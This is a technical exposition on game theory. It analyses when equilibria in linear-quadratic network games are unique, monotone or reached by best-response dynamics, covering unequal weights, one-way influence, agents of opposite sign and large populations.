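Rescaling the agents' actions has the same effect. If agent i's new action is x_i/√K_i, every weight becomes 1 and the link between i and j becomes G̃_ij = √(K_iK_j)G_ij. The equilibrium is unique for every a exactly when |λ_min(G̃)| < 1. Monotonicity therefore depends on the arithmetic mean of each pair of weights, while uniqueness depends on the geometric mean, which is never larger. In the ten-agent game, the links between the tenth agent and the others are 0.5 in the symmetric part of A but 0.3 in G̃, and |λ_min(G̃)| is about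 0.585.

For nine agents with weight 0.1 and a tenth with weight h, the tests compare as follows.

| Test | Upper limit on h |
|---|---|
| Sign-blind test | 0.222 |
| Strong monotonicity | 0.794 |
| Lowest-eigenvalue condition | 1 |
| P-matrix (exact limit for uniqueness) | 2 |

To see where the last limit comes from, suppose the nine have a = 1.8, so that they choose 1 each when the tenth agent is inactive. They then keep the tenth agent at zero if 9h is at least a_10. The tenth agent, acting alone, keeps the nine at zero if 0.1a_10 is at least 1.8, which means a_10 is at least 18. Both outcomes can therefore be equilibria of the same game only if 9h is at least 18, so h must be at least 2. With h = 3 and a_10 = 20, for example, either the nine choose 1 each and the tenth chooses zero, or the tenth chooses 20 and the nine choose zero. In a third equilibrium, the nine choose about 0.22 each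 and the tenth chooses 14.

The exact condition helps most when agents respond to averages. Suppose agent i's weight is c/d_i, where d_i is its number of neighbours. The links of G̃ are then c/√(d_id_j), and by a standard result its eigenvalues lie between −c and c. The equilibrium is therefore unique on every network if c is below 1. On a star with nine outer agents, the simpler condition using the largest weight guarantees uniqueness only for c below 1/3, and the game is monotone only for c below 0.6.

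### Rosen's weights

The idea of weighting agents differently in a uniqueness proof goes back to Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*. Rosen's condition, *diagonal strict concavity*, allows a positive number r_i for each agent. In terms of costs, it requires

Σ_i r_i(F_i(x) − F_i(y))(x_i − y_i) > 0

for any two different lists of actions x and y. If each agent's actions have their own limits, a single list of weights r for which this holds is enough for a unique equilibrium. With every r_i equal to 1, the condition is ordinary strict monotonicity, which the ten-agent game fails. With r_i = 1/K_i, the sum is wᵀ(K⁻¹ + G)w for w = x − y, so the game passes.

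Rosen's theorem assumes bounded action sets, but it still applies here because best responses under substitutes always lie between 0 and a_i. It therefore already gives uniqueness for the linear game. Parise and Ozdaglar consider only equal r_i when they compare their results with Rosen's.

Their own theorem adds most when best responses are curved. Suppose agent i's marginal cost is x_i + f_i(z_i), where f_i is an increasing function whose slope takes the place of the weight. For any x and y, the difference in i's marginal cost is w_i + k_i(Gw)_i, where k_i is the slope of f_i at some point between z_i(x) and z_i(y). Dividing by k_i and adding over agents gives

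Σ_i w_i²/k_i + wᵀGw,

which is positive if the steepest slope times |λ_min| is below 1. At least one agent's term is then positive, and this rules out a second equilibrium. The divisors k_i now depend on which x and y are being compared, whereas Rosen's r_i must be the same for every pair.

The equilibrium can be unique even when no list of weights r satisfies Rosen's condition. Suppose ten agents have the same curved response, with slope 0.9 in one range and 0.1 in another, and each agent can be the only one in the steep range. If some list of weights satisfied the condition, so would every reordering of it, because the agents are interchangeable. The average of all the reorderings, which has equal weights, would satisfy it too. But equal weights fail whenever one slope is 0.9 and the other nine are 0.1, so no list of weights works. *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness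 of Nash Equilibrium* (Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan, 2016) later extended Rosen's condition in another way.

### Best responses still converge

Parise and Ozdaglar prove that when agents have one action each and unequal positive weights, continuous best responses return to the equilibrium after a small disturbance. They assume that every inactive agent would strictly prefer to do less if it could.

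In the linear game, continuous and sequential best responses converge from any starting point even without that assumption. The rescaled game has the same best responses as the original and a strongly convex potential V, so the standard convergence result for games with such a potential applies. Let d_i be agent i's best response minus its current action. Then F_i d_i ≤ −d_i². Under continuous adjustment, V changes at the rate Σ_i F_i d_i/K_i, so it falls at least as fast as Σ_i d_i²/K_i until every d_i is zero. When agents take turns, each move lowers V by at least d_i²/(2K_i).

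Suppose a = 1 for everyone, all ten agents start at zero, and the sensitive agent moves first. It chooses 1. The others then choose 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on down to 0.39, for a total of about 5.5. On its next turn the sensitive agent drops to zero and stays there, while the others settle at 5/9 each.

The lack of monotonicity does affect the path of play. When no action is at zero, the eigenvalues of A govern continuous best-response dynamics. They are the same as those of the symmetric matrix I + G̃, namely about 2.385, 0.9 (with multiplicity eight) and about 0.415. All are real and positive, so deviations eventually die out. But A is not symmetric and its eigenvectors are not orthogonal, so the distance to equilibrium can grow before it shrinks.

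If the nine have a = 1.9 and the tenth has a = 9.1, everyone chooses 1 in equilibrium. Suppose play starts with the nine at 0.75 and the tenth at 2. The tenth agent is already above its equilibrium level, but its best response is 3.025 because the others are so low. Its action rises to about 2.19 before falling, and the distance to equilibrium grows from 1.25 to 1.28.

The growth can be much larger. If 99 agents with weight 0.01 all start slightly below equilibrium and one agent with weight 0.9 starts at it, the distance from equilibrium grows to about two and a half times its initial size. This happens because the agent with weight 0.9 responds to the sum of the 99 small gaps, while the others hardly respond to it. The early part of the adjustment might therefore make the equilibrium look unstable. However, the sum of the agents' squared gaps, each divided by that agent's weight, falls throughout.

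Simultaneous best responses can still overshoot, as they do with equal weights. In the ten-agent game, they multiply one pattern of deviations by 1 − 2.385 = −1.385 each round, so they do not settle at an equilibrium where everyone is active. When a = 1, they converge from zero because the sensitive agent drops out and the largest eigenvalue for the remaining nine is only 1.8. Gradient play with the same step size for every agent converges from any starting point if the step is below 2/2.385 (about 0.84).

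### What monotonicity would have added

Many algorithms for finding equilibria have proofs that assume ordinary monotonicity. Parise and Ozdaglar list several for strongly monotone games, including projected gradient methods and schemes in which agents respond to a smoothed version of their neighbours' total. In *Real and Complex Monotone Communication Games*, Scutari, Facchinei and colleagues (2012) design distributed best-response algorithms that can find an equilibrium even when a game has several, provided the players exchange a limited amount of information.

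Proofs of this kind do not cover the ten-agent game as it stands. If the agents share no constraints, dividing each agent's cost function by its own weight makes the game strongly monotone, and no agent needs to know another's weight. This rescaling may slow gradient play. With the original cost functions, gradient play could use steps of up to 0.84, but with the rescaled ones the limit is about 0.11, because the largest eigenvalue of K⁻¹ + G is 18.5.

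Monotonicity is harder to replace when agents share a constraint, such as a cap on their total use of a resource. Each agent's feasible actions then depend on what the others do, and there are usually many equilibria. A natural choice is one in which the shared constraint has the same Lagrange multiplier for every agent. Such an equilibrium solves the variational inequality on the shared set, and strong monotonicity guarantees that there is only one such equilibrium.

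In the ten-agent game there can be three. Suppose nine agents have a = 5.9 and the tenth has a = 18.1. Each unit of action by one of the nine uses 4 units of the resource, each unit by the tenth uses 9, and 45 units are available.

| Each of the nine | The tenth | Common price of the resource |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 5 | 1.46 |

In the first row, for example, the marginal cost of each of the nine agents is 1 + 0.9 − 5.9 = −4, so one more unit is worth 4 to it, which equals the cost of the necessary resource. For the tenth agent, the value and the cost are both 9. From the first row to the second, the nine agents and the tenth move in opposite directions, in the same proportions as in the earlier example, ¼ to 1. Monotonicity fails for this kind of change. Without the cap, the game has a single equilibrium, in which the nine each play 3.28 and the tenth plays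 zero.

Rosen's weights help here only if prices can differ between agents. The encyclopedia article *Concave game* explains that, for shared constraints, Rosen's theorem gives a unique equilibrium only among those in which the agents' prices have a ratio fixed by the weights r. In this game, minimising V under the cap gives each agent a price proportional to its K_i, so the tenth agent pays nine times as much per unit as the others. The only equilibrium with those prices is the second row's allocation. The theorem uses this ratio because it makes the proof work, which does not by itself justify charging such prices, and a regulator may well prefer a single price.

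Parise and Ozdaglar also give a formula for how an equilibrium responds to small changes in the game, assuming that A + Aᵀ has only positive eigenvalues. When everyone is active in the ten-agent game, this assumption fails, but the equilibrium still moves smoothly because A is invertible. If everyone initially chooses 1 in equilibrium and a then rises by 0.1 for each of the nine, their actions each rise by 0.101 and the tenth agent's falls by 0.82, so total effort rises by only 0.09.

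### The same weights with the sign reversed

Now let nine agents have weight −0.1 and the tenth −0.9, so that actions are complements, and let a = 1 for everyone. The lowest-eigenvalue condition still holds if we use absolute values, because the signs of the weights then don't affect it, but the game has no equilibrium.

Let x be the action of each of the nine and y that of the tenth. In equilibrium,

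x = 1 + 0.8x + 0.1y and y = 1 + 8.1x.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0.61x = −1.1, which is impossible when actions cannot be negative. The nine agents would settle at 5 each on their own. Adding the tenth agent, which always chooses at least 1, raises their actions to at least 5.5 each. The tenth then chooses at least 45, which raises the nine to at least 27 each, and so on without limit.

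This holds for any positive a, not only a = 1. With complements, an equilibrium exists exactly when the spectral radius of |K|G is below 1. Here it is about 1.385, so there is no equilibrium, by the same left Perron vector argument as before. If the other nine agents keep a weight of −0.1, the tenth agent's weight must stay below 0.222 in absolute value for an equilibrium to exist. With substitutes the limit was 2, nine times as large.

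### Several actions per agent

People often choose how much to do of more than one thing. Chen, Zenou and Zhou (2018) modelled agents on a network who each choose a level of two activities, such as crime and education. Parise and Ozdaglar extend the model to substitutes and to limited budgets of time. Written as a cost, and leaving out the agent's index, it is

J = ½x_A² + ½x_B² + βx_Ax_B + k(x_Az_A + x_Bz_B) + m(x_Az_B + x_Bz_A) − a_Ax_A − a_Bx_B.

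The number β, between −1 and 1, links an agent's own two activities. If β is positive, doing more of one activity makes the other more costly. The weight k measures the effect of the neighbours' level of the same activity, and m measures the effect of their level of the other activity. Chen, Zenou and Zhou assumed complements within each activity, so k is negative in their model.

For substitutes on a symmetric network, with the same k and m for everyone and |m| below k, Parise and Ozdaglar show that the game is strongly monotone if

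(k + |m|)|λ_min| < 1 − |β|.

When β differs between agents, the condition for uniqueness must hold for the largest |β|. The equilibrium is then unique even if each agent divides a fixed amount of time between the activities, a case in which the P-matrix property alone would not guarantee uniqueness.

If β is the same for everyone, adding and subtracting an agent's two marginal costs explains the condition. The sum x_A + x_B behaves like the action in a single-activity game with own slope 1 + β and weight k + m, and the difference x_A − x_B behaves like the action in one with own slope 1 − β and weight k − m. As β approaches 1, switching between the activities adds almost nothing to an agent's cost, so even weak effects from neighbours can produce large swings.

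Suppose m = 0, β = 0.4 and ten agents all affect each other. The condition allows k up to 0.6 under substitutes. Under complements, where the highest eigenvalue replaces the lowest, the limit on |k| is 0.6/9, or about 0.067.

When agents have several actions, each agent's weight K_i is a matrix. If these matrices differ only in scale, so that K_i = c_iK̃ with the same K̃ for everyone, the earlier argument still works. Dividing each agent's whole cost by c_i gives a strongly monotone game with the same equilibria, whatever closed convex set each agent chooses from.

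If the matrices differ in other ways, making the game symmetric would require multiplying each agent's list of marginal costs by the inverse of K_i, which mixes the marginal costs of different actions. An agent that splits a fixed amount of time between two activities does best when their marginal costs are equal. If its weights are 0.2 for one activity and 0.8 for the other, dividing by them makes the marginal costs unequal, so the agent's best choice no longer appears optimal. Off-diagonal entries can cause the same problem even without a time budget. Suppose the agent does some of activity A, where its marginal cost is zero, and none of B, where it is positive. If K_i has positive off-diagonal entries, its inverse has negative ones. After the multiplication, A appears to have a negative marginal cost, so the agent appears to benefit from doing more of it.

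Parise and Ozdaglar left open whether the lowest-eigenvalue condition guarantees any of their uniqueness properties when agents have several actions and unequal weights. An example with twenty agents shows that in general it does not. All of them affect each other equally, their two activities are independent in their own costs (β = 0), and they form two groups of ten:

- In the first group, a is 1 for activity A and 0 for activity B. The weight matrix has rows (0.1, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.8).
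- In the second group the activities swap roles, so a is 0 for A and 1 for B, and the weight matrix has rows (0.8, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.1).

Both weight matrices have only positive eigenvalues, the largest being 0.88. Since |λ_min| is 1, the lowest-eigenvalue condition holds. No one in the first group does B, because they gain nothing from it on their own and others' actions only make it less attractive. For the same reason, no one in the second group does A.

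There are nevertheless three equilibria. In one, each member of the first group chooses 1/1.9 ≈ 0.53 of activity A. This lowers the second group's incentive to do B by 0.25 × 5.3 ≈ 1.3, more than their initial incentive of 1, so they do nothing. In another, the groups' roles are reversed. In the third, everyone chooses about 0.23 of their own group's activity. Because every action can be any non-negative number, each of Parise and Ozdaglar's three properties would guarantee a single equilibrium here, so none of them holds.

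The example works because agents are affected more by the other group than by their own. Each agent uses only one activity, so the game reduces to one with a single action per agent, in which links have weight 0.1 within a group and 0.25 between groups. The lowest eigenvalue of this network is −1.6. The original network has no such division, which appears only when all the agents' weight matrices are considered together.

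Later papers study related but different questions. In *United We Fall*, Ebrahimi and Naghizadeh (2024) study agents who take one action in each of two networks, with effects within and between the networks. They give conditions for a unique equilibrium based on the eigenvalues of the separate networks. They find that both the largest and the lowest eigenvalues matter, because strong connections in one network can offset rebounds elsewhere. *Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games* (2026) also includes different kinds of agents, but each agent picks one option from a list instead of setting several levels.

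## One-way influence and agents of opposite sign

*Best-response dynamics in directed network games* (Bayer, Kozics and Szőke, 2021) gives two examples of relationships that are not reciprocal. A city that cleans up its stretch of a river helps the cities downstream, but their actions don't affect it. A gang that extorts money from a shop benefits from the shop's business, while the gang's activity harms the shop.

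On a symmetric network, a change of units can make any game of substitutes symmetric, but this does not work when influence runs only one way or when two agents react to each other with opposite signs. Such games can still have a unique equilibrium, but the agents may never reach it.

### The cycle condition

Let w_ij = K_iG_ij be the effect of agent j's action on agent i's marginal cost. If each agent i changes the units of its action, so that x_i becomes s_ix_i with s_i > 0, then w_ij becomes w_ijs_i/s_j. The product of the effects around a loop, such as w_12w_23w_31, does not depend on the units, because each s_i appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator. In a symmetric matrix, this product equals the one in the opposite direction, w_13w_32w_21. A change of units can therefore make the game symmetric only if the products in the two directions are already equal for every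 loop.

Bayer and colleagues prove that this *cycle condition* is also sufficient, provided w_ij and w_ji always have the same sign or are both zero. They also show that no other game of this kind has a quadratic function that each agent's best response maximises. The condition is the same as Kolmogorov's criterion for reversible Markov chains, except that the w_ij may be negative.

If G is symmetric, the two products are always equal, because both contain each agent's K_i once and each link once. They differ if three agents form a circle and each affects the next with weight 0.6 and the previous one with weight 0.3, which gives products of 0.216 and 0.027. Bayer and colleagues explain the condition by comparing how much a link matters to the agents on each side. If the link between 1 and 2 matters more to 1, and the link between 2 and 3 matters more to 2, then the link between 1 and 3 must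 matter more to 1. In the circle, every link matters more to the next agent along, so the agents cannot be ranked this way.

If both conditions hold, actions have upper limits, and the number of equilibria is finite, then agents who take turns converge to an equilibrium. They can move in any order, as long as no one waits too long for a turn. An agent may overshoot its best response, as long as each move reduces its distance to that response by at least a fixed fraction.

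### Three agents in a ring

Suppose agent 1 affects agent 2, agent 2 affects agent 3, and agent 3 affects agent 1, always with weight k. The product around the loop is k³ in one direction and zero in the other, so the game fails the cycle condition. The game matrix A has rows (1, 0, k), (k, 1, 0) and (0, k, 1), and

det A = 1 + k³.

The smaller principal minors all equal 1. With substitutes, A is therefore a P-matrix for every k, so the equilibrium is unique. If a = 1 for everyone, each agent chooses 1/(1 + k).

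With substitutes, a change that travels around the ring returns with the opposite sign. If agent 1 does e more, agent 2 does ke less, agent 3 does k²e more, and agent 1 should then do k³e less. A second equilibrium with everyone active would need e = −k³e, which only e = 0 satisfies. With complements, the change returns with the same sign, and the determinant is 1 − |k|³. The equilibrium is then unique for every a only if |k| < 1, and with a = 1 there is no equilibrium when |k| ≥ 1.

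Whether agents reach the equilibrium is another matter. The symmetric part of A has k/2 in every place off the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are 1 + k and, twice, 1 − k/2. The game is strongly monotone only for k below 2. The eigenvalues of A itself are 1 + k and

1 − k/2 ± (√3/2)ki.

Under continuous best responses, the real part determines how fast differences between the agents shrink or grow, and the imaginary part determines how fast they travel around the ring. With each circuit, these differences shrink to about 30% of their size at k = 1.5 and grow to about 3.4 times their size at k = 3, until one agent's action reaches zero. At k = 3, actions remain bounded but never settle at the equilibrium of ¼ each unless all three agents start at the same level.

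This cannot happen with substitutes on a symmetric network, even if the weights are unequal. The eigenvalues of A are then real, and they are positive whenever A is a P-matrix.

Rosen's theorem does not cover the ring either when k ≥ 2. Rotating the ring leaves the game unchanged, so by the same averaging argument as before, if any list of weights r satisfies Rosen's condition, equal weights do too. Equal weights fail the condition for these values of k, so no list of weights satisfies it.

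Play can fail to converge at a smaller k when agents jump straight to their best responses. Bayer and colleagues start the ring with k = 1 and a = 1 at (1, 0, 0) and let agents 3, 1 and 2 move in turn. Play goes through (1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), then returns to (1, 0, 0). Activity travels around the ring against the direction of influence. An agent chooses 1 if its predecessor is at 0 and 0 if its predecessor is at 1, so no order of moves can lead from this starting point to the equilibrium of ½ each. With k below 1, the same order of moves converges.

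| Ring of three agents | Substitutes | Complements |
|---|---|---|
| One equilibrium for every a | Any weight | Weight below 1 |
| Strongly monotone | Weight below 2 | Weight below 1 |
| Continuous best responses converge | Weight below 2 | Weight below 1 |
| Simultaneous or sequential best responses converge | Weight below 1 | Weight below 1 |

When k is between 1 and 2, gradient play with substitutes also converges, but only if the step size is below (2 − k)/(1 − k + k²). This limit is 0.29 at k = 1.5 and falls to zero at k = 2.

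### Influence without loops

In a directed star, one agent affects all the others and no one else affects anyone. Parise and Ozdaglar use a star with six agents and links of weight 0.9 to show that a game can pass the sign-blind test without being monotone. The lowest eigenvalue of the symmetric part is 1 − 0.45√5, or about −0.006, so monotonicity only just fails.

The failure of monotonicity does not affect where play ends up. With a = 1, the centre chooses 1 whatever the outer agents do, and each outer agent then chooses 0.1. Simultaneous best responses reach equilibrium in two rounds for any weight and any number of outer agents, although increasing either moves the game further from monotonicity.

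The same is true of any network without loops, such as the cities on a river. The city furthest upstream settles first, then the next one down, and so on. All such networks pass the sign-blind test because the spectral radius of |K|G is zero. Bayer and colleagues show that a network passes the test exactly when some choice of units makes the total influence on each agent less than 1. A network also passes exactly when some choice of units makes the total influence each agent exerts less than 1.

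The second version leads to a short proof of convergence. Let B_i(x) be agent i's best response, and consider the sum

Σ_i s_i|x_i − B_i(x)|.

When agent i closes a gap of size g, its own term in the total falls by s_i g. The other terms together rise by at most g times the sum of s_j|w_ji| over the other agents j, which is less than s_i g for suitable s_i. The total therefore falls whichever agent moves, regardless of the signs of the weights w_ji.

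Agents may also move only part of the way to their best responses, but they must not overshoot. In the ring with k = 0.9, an agent at 1 whose predecessor is also at 1 has a best response of 0.1. If it drops to 0, it is 0.1 away from its best response, down from 0.9. But if all three agents overshoot in this way, they can repeat the cycle that occurs at k = 1 forever.

### Agents of opposite sign

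Let two agents have weights k and −k, with a link of weight 1 in each direction. Then A has rows (1, k) and (−k, 1). The off-diagonal entries cancel in its symmetric part, which is the identity, so the game is strongly monotone however large k is. The cycle condition holds because there are no loops of three or more agents. But no change of units makes the game symmetric, because w_12 and w_21 have opposite signs in any units.

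Each round of simultaneous best responses turns the pair of deviations by 90 degrees and multiplies its length by k. For k above 1, play spirals outwards until one agent's action reaches zero, as in the earlier example with weights 2 and −2. Under continuous adjustment, deviations also rotate, but they shrink at rate 1 for every k.

Continuous adjustment leads to the equilibrium for any two weights of opposite sign, even when the game is not monotone, as with p = 4 and q = −1. With only two actions, bounded play that did not settle would have to approach a closed loop. No such loop can exist, because the area inside it would stay constant over time, while each agent's adjustment towards its best response makes every area of starting points shrink.

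Bayer and colleagues describe a host whose best response is 1 + 2x_2 and a parasite whose best response is 1 − ½x_1. If they take turns, starting from (1, 0), the parasite raises its activity to ½, and the host raises its own to 2 to make up for the harm. The parasite can then live off the host and drops to zero, and the host returns to 1. These moves repeat without ever reaching the equilibrium at (1.5, 0.25). Similar cycles occur whenever the product of the two weights is at least 1 in absolute value, the parasite would be active when the host is at its standalone level, and neither agent's upper limit binds.

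Markets can have the same structure. Monaco and Sabarwal (2012), in *Monotone Comparative Statics in Games with both Strategic Complements and Strategic Substitutes*, discuss a duopoly model by Singh and Vives in which one firm sets a price and the other a quantity. The price-setting firm lowers its price when its rival produces more, and the quantity-setting firm produces more when its rival raises its price. Suppose the price of each good falls by 1 for each unit of its own output and by s for each unit of the other good. With zero costs, the weights are s/2 and −s/(2(1 − s²)). Their product reaches 1 in absolute value at s ≈ 0.89, so firms that take turns responding to each other converge unless their products are nearly identical.

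Monaco and Sabarwal also simplify Becker's model of crime, in which more policing reduces crime and more crime increases policing. In suitable units, the best level of policing equals the level of crime, and the best level of crime is 2 divided by the level of policing. If both sides respond simultaneously, they return to their starting point after four rounds. For example, policing and crime go from (1, 1) to (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 1) and back to (1, 1).

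A pair of agents with opposite signs is also a ring of two. On a ring of n agents whose weights all have absolute value k, a change in one agent's action comes back to that agent with its sign reversed if the number of agents with substitutes is odd. The equilibrium is then unique for every k, and the game is strongly monotone for k below 1/cos(π/n). The same threshold applies to whether continuous best responses return to an equilibrium where everyone is active. If the number of agents with substitutes is even, uniqueness for every a requires k below 1.

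| Agents in the ring | Limit on k with an odd number of substitutes |
|---|---|
| 2 | None |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 1.05 |

In a long ring, the correction arrives so late that even slightly amplifying weights prevent play from settling.

Opposite signs can also keep best responses from converging in groups where everyone affects everyone. Parise and Ozdaglar take the Cournot game with four firms, where all weights are ½ and a = 1, and change the first agent's weight to −1.5. The symmetric part of A then has −½ between the first agent and each of the others, and ½ between each pair of the others. This is the Cournot matrix with the sign of the first agent's action reversed, so the eigenvalues are again 5/2 and ½, and the game is strongly monotone. In equilibrium, the first agent chooses 26/17 ≈ 1.53 and each of the others chooses 2/17 ≈ 0.12.

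Neither form of discrete best response reaches the equilibrium when all four agents start at zero. If they take turns, they choose 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 in the first pass. In the second pass, the first agent rises to 2.31 and the others drop to zero. These two passes then repeat. If all four move at once, they soon enter a three-round cycle in which the first agent chooses 1, 1 and 3.25 while each of the others chooses 0, 0.5 and 0.

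Continuous best-response dynamics still converge. Parise and Ozdaglar prove this with a function that equals half the sum of the agents' squared marginal costs when no agent's action is zero. Strong monotonicity makes this function decrease along the continuous path, but a full jump to a best response can increase it.

### Approximate potentials

If a game is only slightly asymmetric, it may be enough to use a function that is almost a potential. Rokade, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Network Games*, call a function φ an *α-potential* if, whenever one agent changes its action, the change in φ differs from that agent's gain by at most α. For linear-quadratic games they keep the formula from the symmetric case, φ(x) = aᵀx − ½xᵀAx. When agent i moves from x_i to y_i, the discrepancy is

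½(y_i − x_i) Σ_j (w_ji − w_ij)x_j.

If every agent's actions span a range of at most L and never exceed M in absolute value, one can therefore take

α = ½LM max_i Σ_j |w_ij − w_ji|.

Rokade and colleagues then change the learning rule so that agents ignore small gains. An agent switches to its best response only if it would gain more than α + ε, for some small positive ε. Each switch then raises φ by more than ε. Because φ is bounded, there can be only finitely many switches, after which no agent can gain more than α + ε by changing its action. Under a second rule, all agents take small gradient steps at the same time but ignore slopes below a threshold, and play ends up where no agent can gain more than 2α. Neither result requires a unique equilibrium, monotonicity, or agents of the same sign.

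The guarantee is more useful when α is small relative to the payoffs. In one of the paper's examples, four friends influence each other with weights between 0.90 and 0.99 and choose actions between −1 and 1. There α is 0.33 and the largest possible payoff is 3.30. In the three-agent ring with actions between 0 and 1, the formula gives α = k. At k = 1 and a = 1, α is therefore 1, but no agent can gain more than ½ by switching actions, so under the first rule no one would ever move from any starting point. A pair with weights k and −k also has α = k.

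The bound also depends on the units. The earlier ten-agent game has a weighted potential, yet the formula gives α = 3.6 for actions between 0 and 1, so it makes sense to look for better units before applying the bound.

Rokade and colleagues show that α becomes small in several families of large networks, but these families are very close to symmetric. In their sparse random network, for example, each possible link exists with probability 1/N^r, with r > 2. The expected number of links goes to zero as N grows, so a large network almost certainly has no links. In their small-world and star networks, the probability that any link departs from the symmetric pattern also goes to zero.

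The simulations have the same limitation. In 100 networks of 100 agents each, the two weights in a pair are almost always both close to 1 or both close to −1, and they have opposite signs with probability one in a million. The modified best-response rule stopped in all 100 trials, after 851 steps on average. Ordinary sequential best responses settled within 10,000 steps in 89 trials. This is good evidence that ignoring tiny gains saves time in nearly symmetric games with weights of both signs, but the simulations barely test games where many pairs have opposite signs.

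### Comparing equilibria

Games with both signs can have several equilibria, and a single agent with substitutes is enough to change how these relate to each other. Economists often study a change in a game of complements by following its smallest and largest equilibria. Monaco and Sabarwal report from their own earlier work that if one player has a unique best response that strictly falls as others do more, no two equilibria can be ordered, however the other players react. *On the (Non-)Lattice Structure of the Equilibrium Set* shows that in games with substitutes, where some variables may be complements, the set of equilibria has the ordered structure found in games of complements only if it contains a single equilibrium.

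In the linear-quadratic game, the floor at zero allows exceptions, because an agent at zero no longer reacts. The earlier pair with a = −1 and weight −2 has equilibria (0, 0) and (1, 1). If a third agent with substitutes and a < 0 joins them, it stays at zero in both equilibria, so they remain ordered.

The 2012 article also covers changes that make every player want to do more, or at least no less. Under the same condition on one player, no new equilibrium can lie below an old one, because if all the others did less than before, the player with substitutes would do more. Some individual actions may still fall. In one example, an entrant's costs depend on the output of an incumbent whose skilled staff it hires. The incumbent and the entrant produce (½, 7), (2, 4) and (4, 0) in the three equilibria. After demand rises, the equilibria are (1, 10), (1.69, 8.63) and (6, 0), so the incumbent produces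 less in the middle equilibrium than it did before.

Monaco and Sabarwal find that, with two agents, a condition on the agent with substitutes alone is enough to ensure that neither does less when both have more reason to act. In the linear game, suppose the agent with substitutes puts weight p on the other's action. Its standalone level rises by t_1, and the other's rises by t_2. If both are active, the agent with complements always does more. The agent with substitutes does more only if t_1 > pt_2, so that the rise in its own standalone level exceeds its cut in response to the other's increase.

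### Conformists and rebels

People who copy their friends and people who avoid doing what their friends do are natural examples of agents with opposite signs. *Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games* models them as choosing from a list of options instead of a continuous range. A conformist wants to match as many neighbours as possible, a rebel wants to differ from as many as possible, and a stubborn agent never changes. If the network contains only conformists and stubborn agents, or only rebels and stubborn agents, the game has an exact potential and therefore an equilibrium.

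A conformist and a rebel who are linked only to each other have no equilibrium. Whenever their choices match, the rebel wants to switch, and whenever they differ, the conformist does. Adding stubborn neighbours does not create an equilibrium if they are spread evenly over the options, because their influence cancels out. One such pair anywhere in the network rules out an equilibrium for the whole network. In a broad class of random networks where every type occurs with positive probability, a large network almost certainly contains such a pair, so the probability of an equilibrium goes to zero as the network grows.

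An equilibrium exists if no conformist is linked to a rebel. It also exists if, for some option, at least half of each conformist's neighbours are either conformists or stubborn agents committed to that option. All conformists can then choose that option, and the rebels play a potential game among themselves. On a line or a ring with at least three options, an equilibrium exists if and only if every conformist has at least one neighbour who is a conformist or stubborn.

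The non-existence result requires indivisible choices. In the linear-quadratic game, two agents of opposite sign always have an equilibrium, because each can choose an intermediate level. In the result for large networks, a network counts as having no equilibrium even if only two people out of a million keep switching.

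## Very large populations

In a city of a million households, no single household's electricity use moves the evening price, but the average does. Let m be average use. A household whose tariff follows the market price uses less when m is high, while a household on a fixed tariff does not react. Each household's best response is

x = a − km,

where a and k can differ between households. It is simplest to treat the households as a *continuum*, in which each one is negligible and only population averages matter. This is the limit of the earlier game in which all N agents affect each other, if agent i puts weight k_i/N on each of the others and N grows.

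Averaging both sides over the population gives m = ā − k̄m, where ā and k̄ are the means of a and k. The equilibrium average is therefore

m = ā/(1 + k̄),

and everyone's action follows from it. If actions can take any value, there is exactly one equilibrium unless k̄ = −1.

With equal weights, the game matrix for N agents has eigenvalues 1 + k(N − 1)/N and 1 − k/N, which approach 1 + k and 1 as N grows. In the continuum limit, the game is therefore strongly monotone for substitutes (k > 0) of any strength, but for complements (k < 0) only if |k| < 1.

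### The variance of the weights

Suppose each agent changes its action by w, which can differ between agents, and let u be the average change. An agent's marginal cost then changes by w + ku. The game is strongly monotone if, for every choice of w across agents, the population average of w(w + ku) is at least a fixed positive fraction of the average of w².

To find when this holds, let σ² be the variance of the weights and split the change into three parts:

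w = u + c(k − k̄)/σ + r.

The number c measures how far the change goes together with the weight, and r is whatever remains, with mean zero and no correlation with k. The average of w(w + ku) is then

(1 + k̄)u² + σuc + c² + (average of r²),

and completing the square turns this into

(1 + k̄ − σ²/4)u² + (c + σu/2)² + (average of r²).

The game is therefore strongly monotone exactly when

σ² < 4(1 + k̄).

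Equivalently, the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the symmetric part of the game are 1 + (k̄ ± √(k̄² + σ²))/2, and the smallest is positive under the same condition.

Doubling every weight quadruples the variance but at most doubles the right-hand side when k̄ is positive. So unequal substitutes stop being monotone once they are strong enough, although equal ones are monotone at any strength. For weights spread evenly between 0 and 2k̄, this happens at k̄ ≈ 12.9.

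Suppose a tenth of the households have weight 20 and the rest have weight 0. Then k̄ = 2 and σ² = 36, well above the limit of 12. The smallest eigenvalue is about −1.16, so monotonicity fails. For example, if the insensitive households each raise their use by 2 and the sensitive ones each lower theirs by 8, average use rises by 1. Marginal cost then rises by 2 for the insensitive households and by 20 − 8 = 12 for the sensitive ones. The product of the change in use and the change in marginal cost averages 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 96 = −6.

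This is the same failure as in the ten-agent game, and again it does not affect uniqueness. If a is 1 for the insensitive households and 21 for the sensitive ones, everyone chooses 1 in equilibrium. Under continuous best responses, the average moves according to

dm/dt = ā − (1 + k̄)m,

so its gap from equilibrium shrinks at rate 1 + k̄ = 3. Once the average has settled, each household's best response stays fixed and its own gap shrinks at rate 1. Some households can still move away from equilibrium at first, as the sensitive agent did in that game.

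Simultaneous best responses multiply the gap between the average action and its equilibrium value by −k̄ each round, so they diverge in this example if actions are unbounded. Gradient play converges if the step size is below 2/3. The following table generalises the example to a population in which a tenth of the players have weights of absolute value h and the rest have weight 0.

| Property | Limit on h, substitutes | Limit on h, complements |
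|---|---|---|
| Strongly monotone | 9.25 | 4.81 |
| One equilibrium for every positive a, with a floor at zero | None | 10 |
| Continuous best responses converge | None | 10 |
| Simultaneous best responses converge without bounds on actions | 10 | 10 |

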